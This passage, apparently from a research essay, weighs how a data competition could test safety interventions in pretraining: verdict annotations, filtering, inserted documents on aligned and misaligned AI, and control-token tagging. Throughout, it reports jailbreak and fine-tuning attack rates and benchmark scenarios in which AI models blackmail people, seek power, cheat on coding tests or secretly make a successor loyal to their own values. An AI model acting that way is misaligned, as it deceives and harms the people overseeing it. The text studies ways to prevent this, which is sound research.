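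Before post-training, the pretraining verdicts did lower the attack success rate on harmful texts that the models had to complete, to 2.9% compared with 9.9% without verdicts. Ordinary post-training then seems to have erased this difference, perhaps because none of its answers contained verdicts.

General ability hardly changed, averaging 46.8% on six tests compared with 47.6% for the baseline. The protection also survived fine-tuning on harmful examples if the provider mixed in about 30 of its own training samples and added the opening of a verdict to the prompt. Without these two measures, the rate after harmful fine-tuning rose from 7% to 79.5%. The method therefore suits a company that controls access to its model much better than one that releases it for anyone to retrain.

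### Reflection against filtering and rewriting

The same researchers built MedSafetyWorld, the artificial test environment, to compare annotation with its alternatives. It contains 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 effects, some of them harmful. The training text may state that a certain drug leads to heart failure, since patients need to know about side effects. Only the reverse, telling someone which drug would cause heart failure, is unsafe. Filtering deletes statements in the unsafe direction, but a model may still be able to infer them by reversing the facts it has learned.

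The researchers trained small models, with 135 million parameters, and then measured how often each one answered the unsafe questions.

| Training data | Prefilling attack | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Unsafe statements rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Unsafe statements removed, verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Rewriting did worse than removal. The rewrites came from a template that called the effect dangerous, and the higher rates suggest the model still learned from them which drug causes which harm. A more thorough rewrite might have left that out. Any rewriting method that aims to preserve information, including the one Maini and colleagues used, has this problem when the information itself is dangerous. Reframing may be enough for a racist joke, but a synthesis route remains usable after a disclaimer is added.

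The first and third rows can be compared fairly because the two models had the same facts and differed only in the verdicts. No model got verdicts on the unfiltered data, so the gap between the second and third rows combines the effects of removal and annotation. The experiment doesn't show whether annotation alone would beat rewriting.

A stricter filter that removed every statement about a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Some of that fall was inevitable because some permitted questions were about side effects described in the removed statements.

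### The fixed recipe can decide the result

Both annotation studies adapted their post-training to their annotations. In a data competition, the organisers choose one post-training procedure for all submissions, and that choice could determine whether annotation appears to work.

Minder and colleagues measured this by replacing the answers written from their constitution with the original answers from the source datasets. For one of their annotated 3-billion-parameter models, the attack success rate was 39% with the original answers and 12% with the matching ones. The advantage on moral dilemmas also depended on matching answers. At the smaller size, attack success rates across the five models compared, annotated or not, were 13.9% to 19.4% with the matching answers and 35.1% to 43.7% with the originals. The choice of post-training data changed the rate by around 20 points, compared with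 less than nine for the choice of pretraining data.

If the organisers use ordinary post-training, annotation will probably seem less effective than it is. If they post-train on answers that match one team's annotations, that team gets an advantage. They could let each team supply a small post-training set, but then the contest would no longer compare pretraining data alone. They could also post-train each entry twice, once on ordinary data and once on the team's own set, which would at least show how much each result depends on the match between annotations and post-training data.

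The fixed training code also limits how submitters can annotate documents. Minder and colleagues inserted comments in the middle of documents, but changed the code so that the model ignored a comment when predicting the rest of the document. DataComp-LM doesn't allow that change, so a submitter's model would learn that web pages continue after a moral comment interrupts them. Putting the comment at the end avoids the problem. When the researchers tested that version, the model did slightly better on the dilemmas, slightly worse against attacks, and clearly worse on the constitution questions. A competition entry would therefore use a somewhat different method from the published one.

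### Safer text or just better text?

Rewriting can improve training data in ways that have nothing to do with safety. The rewritten postcard page, for example, is a fluent conversation without website debris, and a model trained on many such pages may get better at language in general. Similarly, Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy by replacing poor web image captions with generated ones that had no safety purpose. If the SafeLM classifier raises as many false alarms on Maini and colleagues' data as it did on the other corpus, many of their source pages would have been harmless, and a large part of their rewriting may have improved the data without making it safer.

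Better language skills can also change a safety score. On a sample of the constitution questions, two strong models that had never seen the constitution scored 94.2% and 92.9%, so a more capable model will look better aligned on this test. Jailbreak tests can be biased the other way. Minder and colleagues' judge scores an incoherent answer as safe because it gives the attacker nothing useful, so a model that becomes more coherent can get a worse safety score even if it refuses just as often.

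The remedy is to compare the safety rewrite with a neutral rewrite of the same documents, made by the same generator, in the same formats and at the same length, but without any moral framing. Then

*S*(safety rewrite) − *S*(original) = [*S*(safety rewrite) − *S*(neutral rewrite)] + [*S*(neutral rewrite) − *S*(original)].

The first bracket is the effect of the safety content, and the second is the effect of having a model rewrite the text at all. If the second is nearly as large as the total, the method mostly improves the writing.

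It may be hard to get a neutral rewrite of harmful text, because a generator with safety training may refuse or may soften the text without any notice of the change. Minder and colleagues had a similar problem when they used Claude Sonnet 5 to write the questions for their constitution test. Its safety filter blocked the questions about dangerous capabilities, so they had to write eight of them by hand. When they compared four generators for the comments, an automatic judge accepted 96% to 98% of the comments on harmless documents, but 77% to 91% on documents with a harm score of 4. The choice of generator therefore matters most for the documents that a safety intervention needs to change.

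For some topics, nobody should make the neutral version, because a clear, well-organised rewrite of a rambling text about nerve agents is more dangerous than the original. Organisers could instead delete those documents in the control run and fill the space with neutral rewrites of harmless pages. This tests whether better writing in general explains the result, although it no longer holds the topic fixed.

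The control also costs money. In the earlier example with a 7-billion-parameter generator, the rewriting costs about half as much as a training run, and training the model adds the cost of a full run. Teams could share one control, as with random deletion, but only if they all use the same generator and rewrite the same documents.

The matching control for annotation is a neutral comment. The summaries that Minder and colleagues tested are close to this, but a first-person summary would be closer because any difference in results would then be due to the values alone.

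### Is a moral comment a paraphrase or external data?

DataComp-LM's filtering track permits paraphrases but not external data. Suppose a submitter appends to a pool document the kind of comment that Minder and colleagues used. The comment is based on the document, which counts in favour of allowing it, but also on a constitution that is not in the pool, which counts against.

One of their experiments shows that the second source matters. They removed every conversation that cited a certain article of the constitution from the post-training data, then gave the finished models prompts to which that article applied. The model without comments never cited the article, while the model with comments cited it at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over five articles. It could only have learned about the article from the comments, which therefore added information that the pool doesn't contain.

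An even clearer case is the comments, about a tenth of the total, that state a fact about the assistant's identity, such as its name or the laboratory that made it. No web page about parcels or postcards implies such a fact. The researchers included these facts for a test they later abandoned, and none of their results depend on them. A rule that allowed any comment would let submitters teach a model almost anything in comments of a few dozen tokens each. All the comments together total 2.7 billion tokens, equal to 2.7 million inserted documents of 1,000 tokens each.

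The objection to a strict reading is that the filtering track already lets an outside classifier decide which documents to keep. The verdicts in *Beyond Safe Data* do little more than write that decision into the text. If the classifier has ten possible labels, each verdict carries at most about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10). A 53-token comment from a vocabulary of 49,152 could in principle carry up to about 826 bits (53 × log₂ 49,152). Real sentences carry far less because they are predictable, but unlike a verdict, they still have room for facts and arguments.

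It therefore makes sense to draw the line between labels from a fixed list and free text. Labels are close enough to filtering that the filtering track could allow them, but a free-text moral comment is external data, which belongs in the mixing track under the current rules. The case for this line is stronger in an alignment contest than in a capability contest. The ban on external data is meant to stop submitters from importing material that raises their score without improving how they process the pool, and a constitution is that kind of material when the score measures values.

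This leaves open whether the document matters to the comment's effect. Organisers could find out by shuffling the comments, so that each one follows a document it wasn't written for. The words in the training data would stay the same, but the comments would no longer be about the documents they follow. Minder and colleagues tried seven variations of their method, but not this one. If shuffled comments worked just as well, the pool documents would serve only as places to put new text, and the submitter might as well add the comments as separate documents.

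## What changes when submitters may insert synthetic documents?

A separate document gives a submitter more freedom than a comment does, because it doesn't have to come after a document from the pool. It can also add material that the pool lacks, which filtering can't do. For example, if the pool has no accounts of AI systems that accept being switched off, a submitter can add some. DataComp-LM's pool stops at the end of 2022, so it contains nothing about rules a developer wrote later or about an AI character with a newly invented name.

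Natural examples of AI systems behaving well seem to be scarce. *Alignment Pretraining* tested a filter on 529 labelled documents, mostly ones that contained science-fiction terms or came from collections on AI safety. Of these, 230 concerned misaligned AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people, and the paper describes positive portrayals as rare. The sample wasn't random, so it can't be used to estimate proportions for the web as a whole.

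### Fifteen million documents about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* tested whether text about AI shapes how models behave. It trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text from DataComp-LM, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The midtraining data included 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to train the models on the test format.

The main test has 4,174 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of them from articles and podcasts on AI safety and the other 1,503 from a textbook on the subject. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned and brings the AI some advantage, such as more power. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values.

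Language models wrote the synthetic documents from the article questions only. For each question, they wrote an average of 2,815 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action and 2,780 in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents look like news reports, research papers or film plots, and they explain why the AI rejected the alternative. The full set has 14.9 million documents and about 11 billion tokens. Each model in the main insertion runs received 5 billion tokens of either aligned or misaligned documents in pretraining and another 0.5 billion in midtraining, about 1% of its training text.

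The researchers also used a list of terms to make a filtered corpus. They dropped any document that mentioned, for example, "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language model", and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". This removed 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, which they replaced by repeating randomly chosen documents from the rest.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, where guessing would give 50%. For the last two columns, the prompt told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

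| Training data | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned documents | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Filtered, plus aligned documents | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% | 5.9% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned documents | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |

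Adding aligned documents lowered the rate far more than filtering did. All the models then had the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. This post-training narrowed the gap between the unfiltered model and the one trained with aligned documents to 24 points.

This post-training was a fairly weak baseline, though, because its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic requests, while the questions are about deception and power-seeking. OLMo 2 7B, another group's open model of similar size, scored 7.7% on the article questions with the same prompt and none of these documents. The comparison is loose because its pretraining also differed, but it suggests that inserting documents isn't the only way to do well on this test.

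Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points, from 49% for the unfiltered model to 45% for the one with aligned documents throughout. Much of the fall came from two tests, easy science questions (85% to 74%) and physical common sense (66% to 55%). When the researchers added the same documents to the filtered corpus, those two scores hardly changed, but the score on school mathematics fell from 35% to 24%. The drops may therefore be random variation between runs, but one run per condition is too few to tell.

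Aligned documents also gave no protection against a known failure in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad advice, such as dangerous medical tips, starts to behave badly in general. All four main models failed this way.

### Filtering and insertion together

The first four rows of the table cross the two operations. On the article questions before post-training,

- filtering alone lowers the rate by 44.7 − 30.9 = 13.8 points
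- insertion alone lowers it by 44.7 − 9.2 = 35.5 points
- both together lower it by 44.7 − 4.2 = 40.5 points.

The separate effects of filtering and insertion add up to 49.3 points, more than the unfiltered model's entire rate of misaligned choices, so they had to overlap to some extent. Filtering lowers the rate by 13.8 points without the aligned documents, but by only 5.0 points with them. It still removes a larger share of the remaining misaligned choices when the documents are inserted (54%, compared with 31% without them). On the textbook questions, filtering removes a smaller share with insertion (32%) than without it (45%).

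After post-training, filtering lowers the rate by only 2 more points when the model has already read aligned documents. Without the prompt about being helpful and harmless, the filtered corpus has the higher rate, at 15.6% compared with 13.2% for the unfiltered one. *Alignment Pretraining* concludes that filtering adds too little to justify the effort. That is reasonable for this test, but with rates this close to zero, a harder test might show a larger difference between the two models. The conclusion also applies only to filtering discussion of AI. A filter for weapons knowledge works by withholding facts, which aligned documents cannot remove once a model has learned them.

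A contest with separate filtering and insertion tracks wouldn't show how well the two winning submissions work together. But the organisers would already have the baseline and both winning models, so they could complete the same four-way comparison by training one more model with both submissions applied.

### Does content matter more than structure?

In *Alignment Pretraining*, each document shows an AI facing a particular choice. A developer could also write documents about general principles. In *Constitutional Midtraining*, Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026) started from Anthropic's Constitution, the company's statement of the values it wants its models to have. They extracted 40 values, sorted them into four groups, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write documents about each group, varying the document type, the subject area and the kind of AI system. The corpus came to 394 million tokens.

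The researchers midtrained Nemotron-3-Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, on the synthetic documents, always mixed with ordinary pretraining text. They trained four versions, with the documents either in a deliberate order or evenly mixed, and either with or without a passage of explicit reasoning. A control model received only ordinary text. They tested all five models after midtraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further training on school mathematics.

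In a test that gives a model a chance to blackmail someone, the models with constitutional documents did so less often than the control, by 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points at the three stages. They also kept their advantage on unfamiliar safety questions, with no loss of general ability. Other gains disappeared after fine-tuning, including those on tests where a user pushes back over two turns or where two values conflict. The order of the documents and the reasoning passages had little or no lasting effect, so Cho and colleagues conclude that the presence of constitutional content matters more than its structure.

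If they are right, an organiser's most important decision is whether to allow insertion. A filter-only contest would rule out most of the benefit, while one that allowed insertion but no control over order would lose little. Entries in an insertion track could also be hard to rank. If several teams write sensible documents about the same values, their scores may differ by less than two runs of the same entry would.

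The control model was trained on ordinary text, while the other models' training data discussed the constitution's values and included more text about AI systems and more text written by Claude. The experiment shows that this combination helped, but not which part of it did. The researchers also acknowledge that no model received the same content in post-training, so the gain may not depend on inserting it earlier.

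### Documents that resemble the test

*Alignment Pretraining* is more open to the objection that its models were trained on material too close to the test. For each article question, the training data included thousands of documents about nearly the same situation. A reader discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong guessed that this similarity explained much of the effect, partly because other positive texts about AI had worked less well.

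Those texts were fiction. One set, totaling 881 million tokens, retold public-domain novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, with a kind AI companion added. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Both did much worse than the documents based on test questions. One of the researchers replied that the stories contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the character should behave. The paper says that both this difference and the other documents' similarity to the test could explain the gap, and concedes that similarity may be the main reason.

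The textbook questions played no part in writing the documents, so they control for resemblance between the documents and the test questions. The gain on them was almost as large (33.7 points, compared with 35.5), so the models hadn't just memorised particular scenarios. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-option format and on overlapping themes. A trained model could do well on both by learning that the AI in this sort of dilemma picks the noble option.

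OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) trained a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on about 340 million tokens of the same kind of documents. One version read aligned documents, another read misaligned ones, and a third skipped this stage. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

On the original questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though closer together. On most of the seven chat tests, the kind of document the model was trained on made little difference. On tests where the model acts as an agent, such as coding tasks that it can only pass by cheating, the three averages did not differ significantly. The benefit shrank as the tests became less like the documents. The original experiment mixed in ordinary text and used a different model with much lighter post-training,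 which may explain part of the difference in results.

The evidence for wider transfer is stronger on blackmail. Blackmail was one of only two chat tests on which OpenAI found a clear difference between the two kinds of document, and the aligned documents did better on it. Cho and colleagues also found their largest lasting gain on blackmail.

Inserting synthetic documents that resemble the test isn't cheating in itself. Liu, Neubig and Xiong, in work presented at ICML, found that the benefit of midtraining data depends largely on how close it is to the later task. A submitter who wants to prevent blackmail should be free to write about blackmail, but the organisers can't treat the resulting score as a measure of general good character. If they publish the categories of harm, they should keep at least one whole type of test secret, such as an agent task, and report its score separately.

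### The text that makes room

If submitters can choose which pool documents their text replaces, they can filter the pool as well as add to it. In the earlier example, 80 million tokens of new documents replaced a random sample of the pool that contained only 4 million harmful tokens. A submitter who replaced only harmful documents would remove 80 million harmful tokens, a fifth of the pool's harmful text. Any improvement could then come from the new documents or from the removal of harmful ones.

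Equal displacement makes insertion entries comparable with the baseline and with each other. The organisers draw one random list of pool documents, and every insertion entry of the same size replaces the documents on that list. The baseline keeps them. Each entry then differs from the baseline only in the inserted text and the text it replaced, and any two entries of the same size differ only in the inserted text.

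*Alignment Pretraining* didn't use this control against its main baseline. It lists the synthetic tokens as an addition to the 550 billion that the unfiltered model received. An extra 1% of training is unlikely to explain a drop of 35 points, but in a contest with a fixed budget, the synthetic tokens would displace others. The models trained with aligned and misaligned documents received equal amounts, so displacement can't explain the difference between those two.

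In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B either on synthetic documents linking AI with compassion for animals or on questions and answers with similar content. The first version scored 77% on their test of compassion and the second 40%. But the first learned from 5.12 million tokens and the second from only 0.19 million, because a model trained on questions and answers usually learns only from the answers. The researchers say they are comparing whole training procedures, which is fair, but the 37-point gap can't show that documents teach values better than questions and answers do.

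### Would any clean text have helped?

Generated documents are tidy and fluent, and the ones in these studies are mostly about AI. A model might improve because of either feature, whatever the AI in the documents does. As with rewriting, the remedy is neutral text by the same generator, in the same forms and at the same length, but here two neutral sets are better than one. The first could be about AI systems doing uncontroversial work, such as planning bus routes, and the second could have nothing to do with AI. Then

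*S*(aligned) − *S*(pool text) = [*S*(aligned) − *S*(neutral, about AI)] + [*S*(neutral, about AI) − *S*(neutral, other topics)] + [*S*(neutral, other topics) − *S*(pool text)].

The first bracket is the effect of the message, the second that of the subject and the third that of clean synthetic prose.

*Alignment Pretraining* reports no results for models given neutral documents, and neither Cho and colleagues nor OpenAI gave their models any. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) comes closest, with a "safe-control" corpus for comparison with its documents about unsafe behaviour. The same kind of pipeline generates both by combining a list of behaviours with a list of document types. The match isn't exact, because each safe topic has its own background description while the unsafe topics share one.

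Several studies compared documents with opposite messages, which holds the style constant. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI chooses crews for trading ships. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit. A control model trained on the same number of tokens of unrelated ordinary text. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on cases where both motives lead to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the motives conflict. With 190 million tokens of midtraining each, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time.

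Both models were trained on clean prose, so that can't explain the result. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values depending on which specification their synthetic documents discuss.

The results for realistic safety tests are less clear. In *Alignment Pretraining*, misaligned documents slightly raised the rate of misaligned choices on the article questions before post-training. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout chose the misaligned action 20.9% of the time, compared with 33.5% for the model with no inserted documents. This 12.6-point improvement is about half the improvement from aligned documents. On the textbook questions, the share is more than two thirds. Part of the benefit of aligned documents may therefore come from something that both kinds share. The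 effect isn't dependable, since misaligned documents inserted only during midtraining raised the rate to 42.3%.

OpenAI found the same pattern on its chat tests, where models trained with either kind of document did at least as well as models trained with neither. It suggests that training on any documents about alignment makes the subject more prominent in the model, which might then learn good behaviour more easily in later training. The neutral documents would help to test this. If neutral documents about bus routes had no effect while both kinds of alignment document helped, the subject of alignment would be the likely cause. If all three kinds helped equally, the cause would be something more ordinary than the subject of alignment.

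### Describing a rule and showing it

Baines and colleagues tested a charter with seven rules, and one of their fine-tuning sets demonstrated only five. Midtraining on documents about all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents that showed a dispatcher following those two rules with general descriptions of the rules, using the same number of tokens. Submitters therefore seem better off showing an AI acting on a rule than describing the rule.

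These gains were also fragile. When 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples favoured profit, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. An organiser's fixed post-training set could accidentally weaken an entry in the same way, so the set is worth checking for examples that contradict what submitters are likely to teach. Midtraining on up to 50 million tokens didn't change the behaviour of a smaller model with about 4 billion parameters. As with annotation, a contest at DataComp-LM's smallest scale could miss the effect.

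### What an insertion track ranks

Suppose submitters may devote a share *c* of the budget of B tokens to new text. The model then trains on (1 − *c*)B tokens from the pool and *c*B tokens that the submitter has written or generated. In the outside-data tracks of DataComp and DataComp-LM, *c* can be as high as 1, so a submitter can ignore the pool. Even when *c* is 1%, if everyone removes the same pool documents to make room, the entries differ only in the new text.

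An insertion track therefore ranks teams on the documents they write. The winner may have chosen better situations to write about, used a better generator or guessed more accurately what the secret tests contain. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that the choice of generator substantially affected the trained model. The ranking is useful because developers need to know what to write, but a high place is weak evidence of how well a team can clean or select web text. Organisers shouldn't put such entries on the same leaderboard as filters.

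### How a cap changes the ranking

The order of the entries can also depend on how much new text the rules allow. Imagine one team that writes short articles repeating a few lessons, and another that writes varied stories. The first corpus works quickly but soon has nothing more to teach. Let the improvement in points after *t* million tokens be

15 × (1 − e^(−*t*/10)) for the articles and 30 × (1 − e^(−*t*/100)) for the stories.

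DataComp-LM's smallest scale has a budget of 8.2 billion tokens, so a cap of 0.1% allows 8.2 million tokens. At that cap, the articles gain 8.4 points and the stories 2.4. A cap of 1% allows 82 million tokens, and the stories then gain 16.8 points and the articles 15.0. The curves are invented, but real corpora surely differ in how quickly they raise scores as tokens are added. If stories contain a twentieth as much direct description as articles, a submitter would need 10 billion tokens of stories to match 500 million tokens of articles, which is more than the entire budget at this scale.

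The evidence doesn't point to one correct cap. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's 5.12 million tokens would fit under a 0.1% cap, but they used them to fine-tune a finished model, and the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. In Cho and colleagues' study, the documents with reasoning passages totaled 257.6 million tokens and those without totaled 136.8 million, yet the longer version had no lasting advantage. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a model with 0.5 billion synthetic tokens, all in midtraining, did better on the article questions before post-training than one with 5.5 billion throughout (6.0% against 9.2%), but worse afterwards (13.8% against 9.3%). The timing of the synthetic documents also differed between these two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount.

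Organisers could run every entry at two caps on synthetic documents, such as 0.1% and 1%, and publish both rankings. This doubles the number of training runs, but it shows whether a corpus wins because it is more effective per token or because it contains more useful material. A cap also protects general ability. Liu, Neubig and Xiong found that mixing ordinary pretraining data with specialised text worked much better than switching entirely to specialised text.

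The price of generation alone won't limit how much synthetic text submitters insert. *Alignment Pretraining* generated roughly 1 billion tokens with two commercial models for about $500. At that rate, 82 million tokens would cost around $41. By comparison, training one of the paper's own models cost about $35,000.

The cap should count repeats, as the training budget does. Otherwise a submitter could write 1 million tokens, list them 82 times and claim to have used an eightieth of the allowance. The cap should also cover free-text comments attached to pool documents, or a team that had used up its allowance on new documents could keep adding text through comments.

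## Can tagging with control tokens be tested under a fixed recipe?

Tags would use very little of a cap on new text, since one marker per harmful document came to only 0.4 million tokens in the earlier example. They are harder to test because their benefit depends largely on whether the organisers supply the marker at test time.

### Conditional training, step by step

The standard way to train with tags is conditional training, which has four steps:

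1. Split each document into segments, such as sentences, and score each segment with a classifier.
2. Put a "good" marker in front of every segment that passes a threshold, and a "bad" marker in front of the rest.
3. Train the model on the marked text in the usual way.
4. At test time, put the "good" marker in front of whatever the model is about to write.

In the forum post about refunds, "Say the parcel never came" would get the "bad" marker, and a sentence about the shop's opening hours would get the "good" marker.

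Write *x* for a segment and *h* for everything before it. Apart from the cost of predicting the markers themselves, training lowers

−Σ log *p*(*x* | *h*, good) − Σ log *p*(*x* | *h*, bad),

where the first sum runs over the good segments and the second over the bad ones. A filter that worked on segments would keep only the first sum. The second sum adjusts the same parameters, so the model still learns words, facts and grammar from the bad segments, but it learns to produce that kind of text after the other marker.

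After the "good" marker, a model that fitted the marked text perfectly would write roughly what a model trained on the filtered text would. Any advantage over filtering therefore has to come from what the model learns from the bad text. Tagging also can't correct the classifier's mistakes. Suppose 5% of segments are harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Then 0.5 / (0.5 + 90.25), or about 0.55%, of the text marked "good" is still harmful, the same share as in the filtered text.

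The marker should help more when the prompt itself is hostile. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain this by writing an ordinary model's prediction as

*p*(next | context) = Σ *p*(next | context, *f*) · *p*(*f* | context),

where *f* is the kind of text and the sum runs over all kinds. Without a marker, the model has to guess *f* from the context, so a few abusive lines in the prompt make abusive text more likely. A marker states *f* outright, and the guess drops out. In practice, nothing forces a trained model to trust the marker over the prompt.

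### The 2023 comparison

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared conditional training with filtering on the same data. The goal was to train models that don't use toxic language, don't leak personal information, and follow a style guide for Python code. Each model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The paper also tested three methods that change the loss. One lowers the probability of bad text, and the other two give more weight to better-scoring text.

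Conditional training cut the average toxicity score of the models' unprompted writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It was the only method with one of the best trade-offs between good behaviour and general ability on all three tasks. Filtering also did well and came first on code style, but it reduced general ability the most on two tasks.

The comparison was close to a data competition. Korbak and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each method, but ordinary training, filtering and conditional training ended up with the same values within each task. The filtered runs also used the full training budget by repeating the remaining documents. Conditional training differed from a normal entry only in its two extra vocabulary items and its use of the marker at test time.

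The comparison with filtering was less even than it looks. The filter dropped whole documents with a poor average score, while the tagger marked single sentences or lines of code, so it could catch an abusive sentence in a polite article that the filter would keep. The researchers say that tagging worked substantially better on segments than on whole documents, so some of its lead may come from the smaller units. The same classifier also scored both the training text and the finished models' output, so a model that learned to produce harmful text the classifier misses would look safer than it was.

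Korbak and colleagues then had another language model search for prompts that would cause bad behaviour. On toxicity and personal information, conditional training still did up to ten times better than ordinary training after ten rounds. But the scores worsened with each round, with no clear sign of levelling off.

Adding the markers from the start of training also helped. On personal information, a model trained with markers throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for one that got them only in the second half.

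Korbak and colleagues mention later work in which the developers of PaLM 2, a Google model, got good results on toxicity with markers on only a fraction of the data. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) cites the 2023 result as early work, but its method trains on a judge model's preferences between generated continuations, which a competition with fixed training code would rule out.

Castillo and colleagues moved the labels out of the text and into a separate encoder, which the part of the model that writes the text can read but not change. The model has 844 labels, each for a feature of the upcoming text, compared with two in the 2023 model. In the developers' own tests, it resisted adversarial prompts that defeated the prompt-based and activation-based steering of comparable models. A smaller version also outperformed an ordinary model with the same recipe and number of parameters.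 However, submitters could not enter it in a data competition, because the separate encoder changes the architecture.

### A tag for harmful text only

Maini and colleagues use a single marker, which stands for "potentially unsafe content" and never appears in safe text. They insert it at random positions in each unsafe passage until it makes up 5% of the length. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate. A harmful document of 1,000 tokens would contain about 50 markers. In the earlier example of 400,000 harmful documents, the markers would take up 20 million tokens, or 0.25% of the budget.

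Because the positions are random, the model learns that in harmful text the next token is the marker about one time in twenty, and in safe text almost never. So, roughly,

*p*(marker next | text) ≈ 0.05 × *p*(text is harmful | text).

The probability the model assigns to the marker works as a harm detector, and Maini and colleagues use it to steer what the model writes. Their method, Safe Beam Search, keeps several drafts of an answer. At each step, it extends each draft with several possible next tokens and checks how likely the marker would be to follow each resulting candidate. It discards the half of the candidates where the marker is most likely and keeps the most probable of the rest. Because the cut is relative, half of the candidates survive it even if all of them are harmful.

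This takes far more computation than ordinary generation. With 10 drafts and 10 possible next tokens for each, the model has to evaluate 100 candidates for every token it writes.

Tagging also requires changes to post-training. Maini and colleagues put the marker into a small share of the post-training examples so that the model would keep associating it with harm.

To test whether the tag belongs in pretraining, they compared their tagged model with one that had standard pretraining and was given the tag only in finetuning. After further training on harmless school mathematics, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the first model and about 30% against the second. The models probably differed in more than the timing of the tag, because the 8% matches the result for the full system, which also included rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. Without the tag, those additions had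 already cut the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%.

If "standard pretraining" means the raw data, as it does elsewhere in the paper, it is fairer to compare the drop from each kind of tagging. Tagging in finetuning lowered the rate from 38.8% to about 30%, and tagging in pretraining lowered it from 20.0% to about 8%. The second drop is larger, at roughly 12 points against 9, but the difference is about 3 points rather than 22. The experiment by Korbak and colleagues is better evidence for tagging early, because their models trained on the same text.

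### How much of the gain belongs to the decoder?

The decoder is the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text, and Safe Beam Search is an unusual one. The fall from 20.0% to 8.4% is a joint effect of the tag and this decoder. To separate them, organisers would test the tagged model with both decoders:

*S*(tagged, Safe Beam) − *S*(untagged, ordinary) = [*S*(tagged, Safe Beam) − *S*(tagged, ordinary)] + [*S*(tagged, ordinary) − *S*(untagged, ordinary)].

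The first bracket is what the decoder adds once the tag is in the data. The second is what the tag does on its own, and it is the only part that a contest ranking data under one standard decoder can test. Maini and colleagues found that their safety-pretrained base models had much lower attack success rates than the standard one, both with and without Safe Beam Search. But those models also trained on the rewritten text and the refusals, so the result doesn't isolate the tag's own effect. The published totals attribute at most 11.6 of the 30.4 points between raw data and the full system to the tag and decoder together, and the decoder's share of that is unknown.

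Even the first bracket changes two things at once, the decoding method and the marker check. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, the standard test samples each token from the ten most likely, while the Safe Beam test runs a beam search with 10 drafts. Beam search favours the most probable text, and that alone could change how often a model complies. The right control would be an ordinary beam search with 10 drafts and no marker check.

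Instead of using the decoder, a developer could check each draft with the harm classifier that assigned the tags and discard any it flags. This can be done with a model trained on any data, tagged or not. If it works equally well, the advantage of tagging is convenience, since the model can then detect harmful text without a separate classifier.

Safe Beam Search also complicates the scoring. When the model writes the marker, generation stops, and a deployed system could show a fixed safe reply instead. That is fine if the request was harmful, but otherwise the user loses an answer. A contest would have to count these stops as refusals, because a model that stopped constantly would otherwise look very safe.

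### Tagging documents with their source

A tag can also identify a document's source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the source's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document as plain text. The address is part of the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict it. The researchers remove the addresses for the last 10% of training so that the model learns to work without them.

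Their main experiments are useful here because they used DataComp-LM's own filtered dataset. Each model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on ten general tests, run with no address in the prompt.

| Training text | Average |
|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7 |
| Addresses on everything | 50.3 |
| Addresses on 90%, shuffled together with 10% without | 56.4 |
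| Addresses on the first 90%, none on the last 10% | 56.7 |
| The same, with each address replaced by a random string | 56.7 |

The method with a final phase matched an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but when they repeated the last tenth of ordinary training on different data, the average varied by 0.1. The random strings worked as well as real addresses, so the model seems to benefit from knowing which documents belong together, regardless of what the labels mean.

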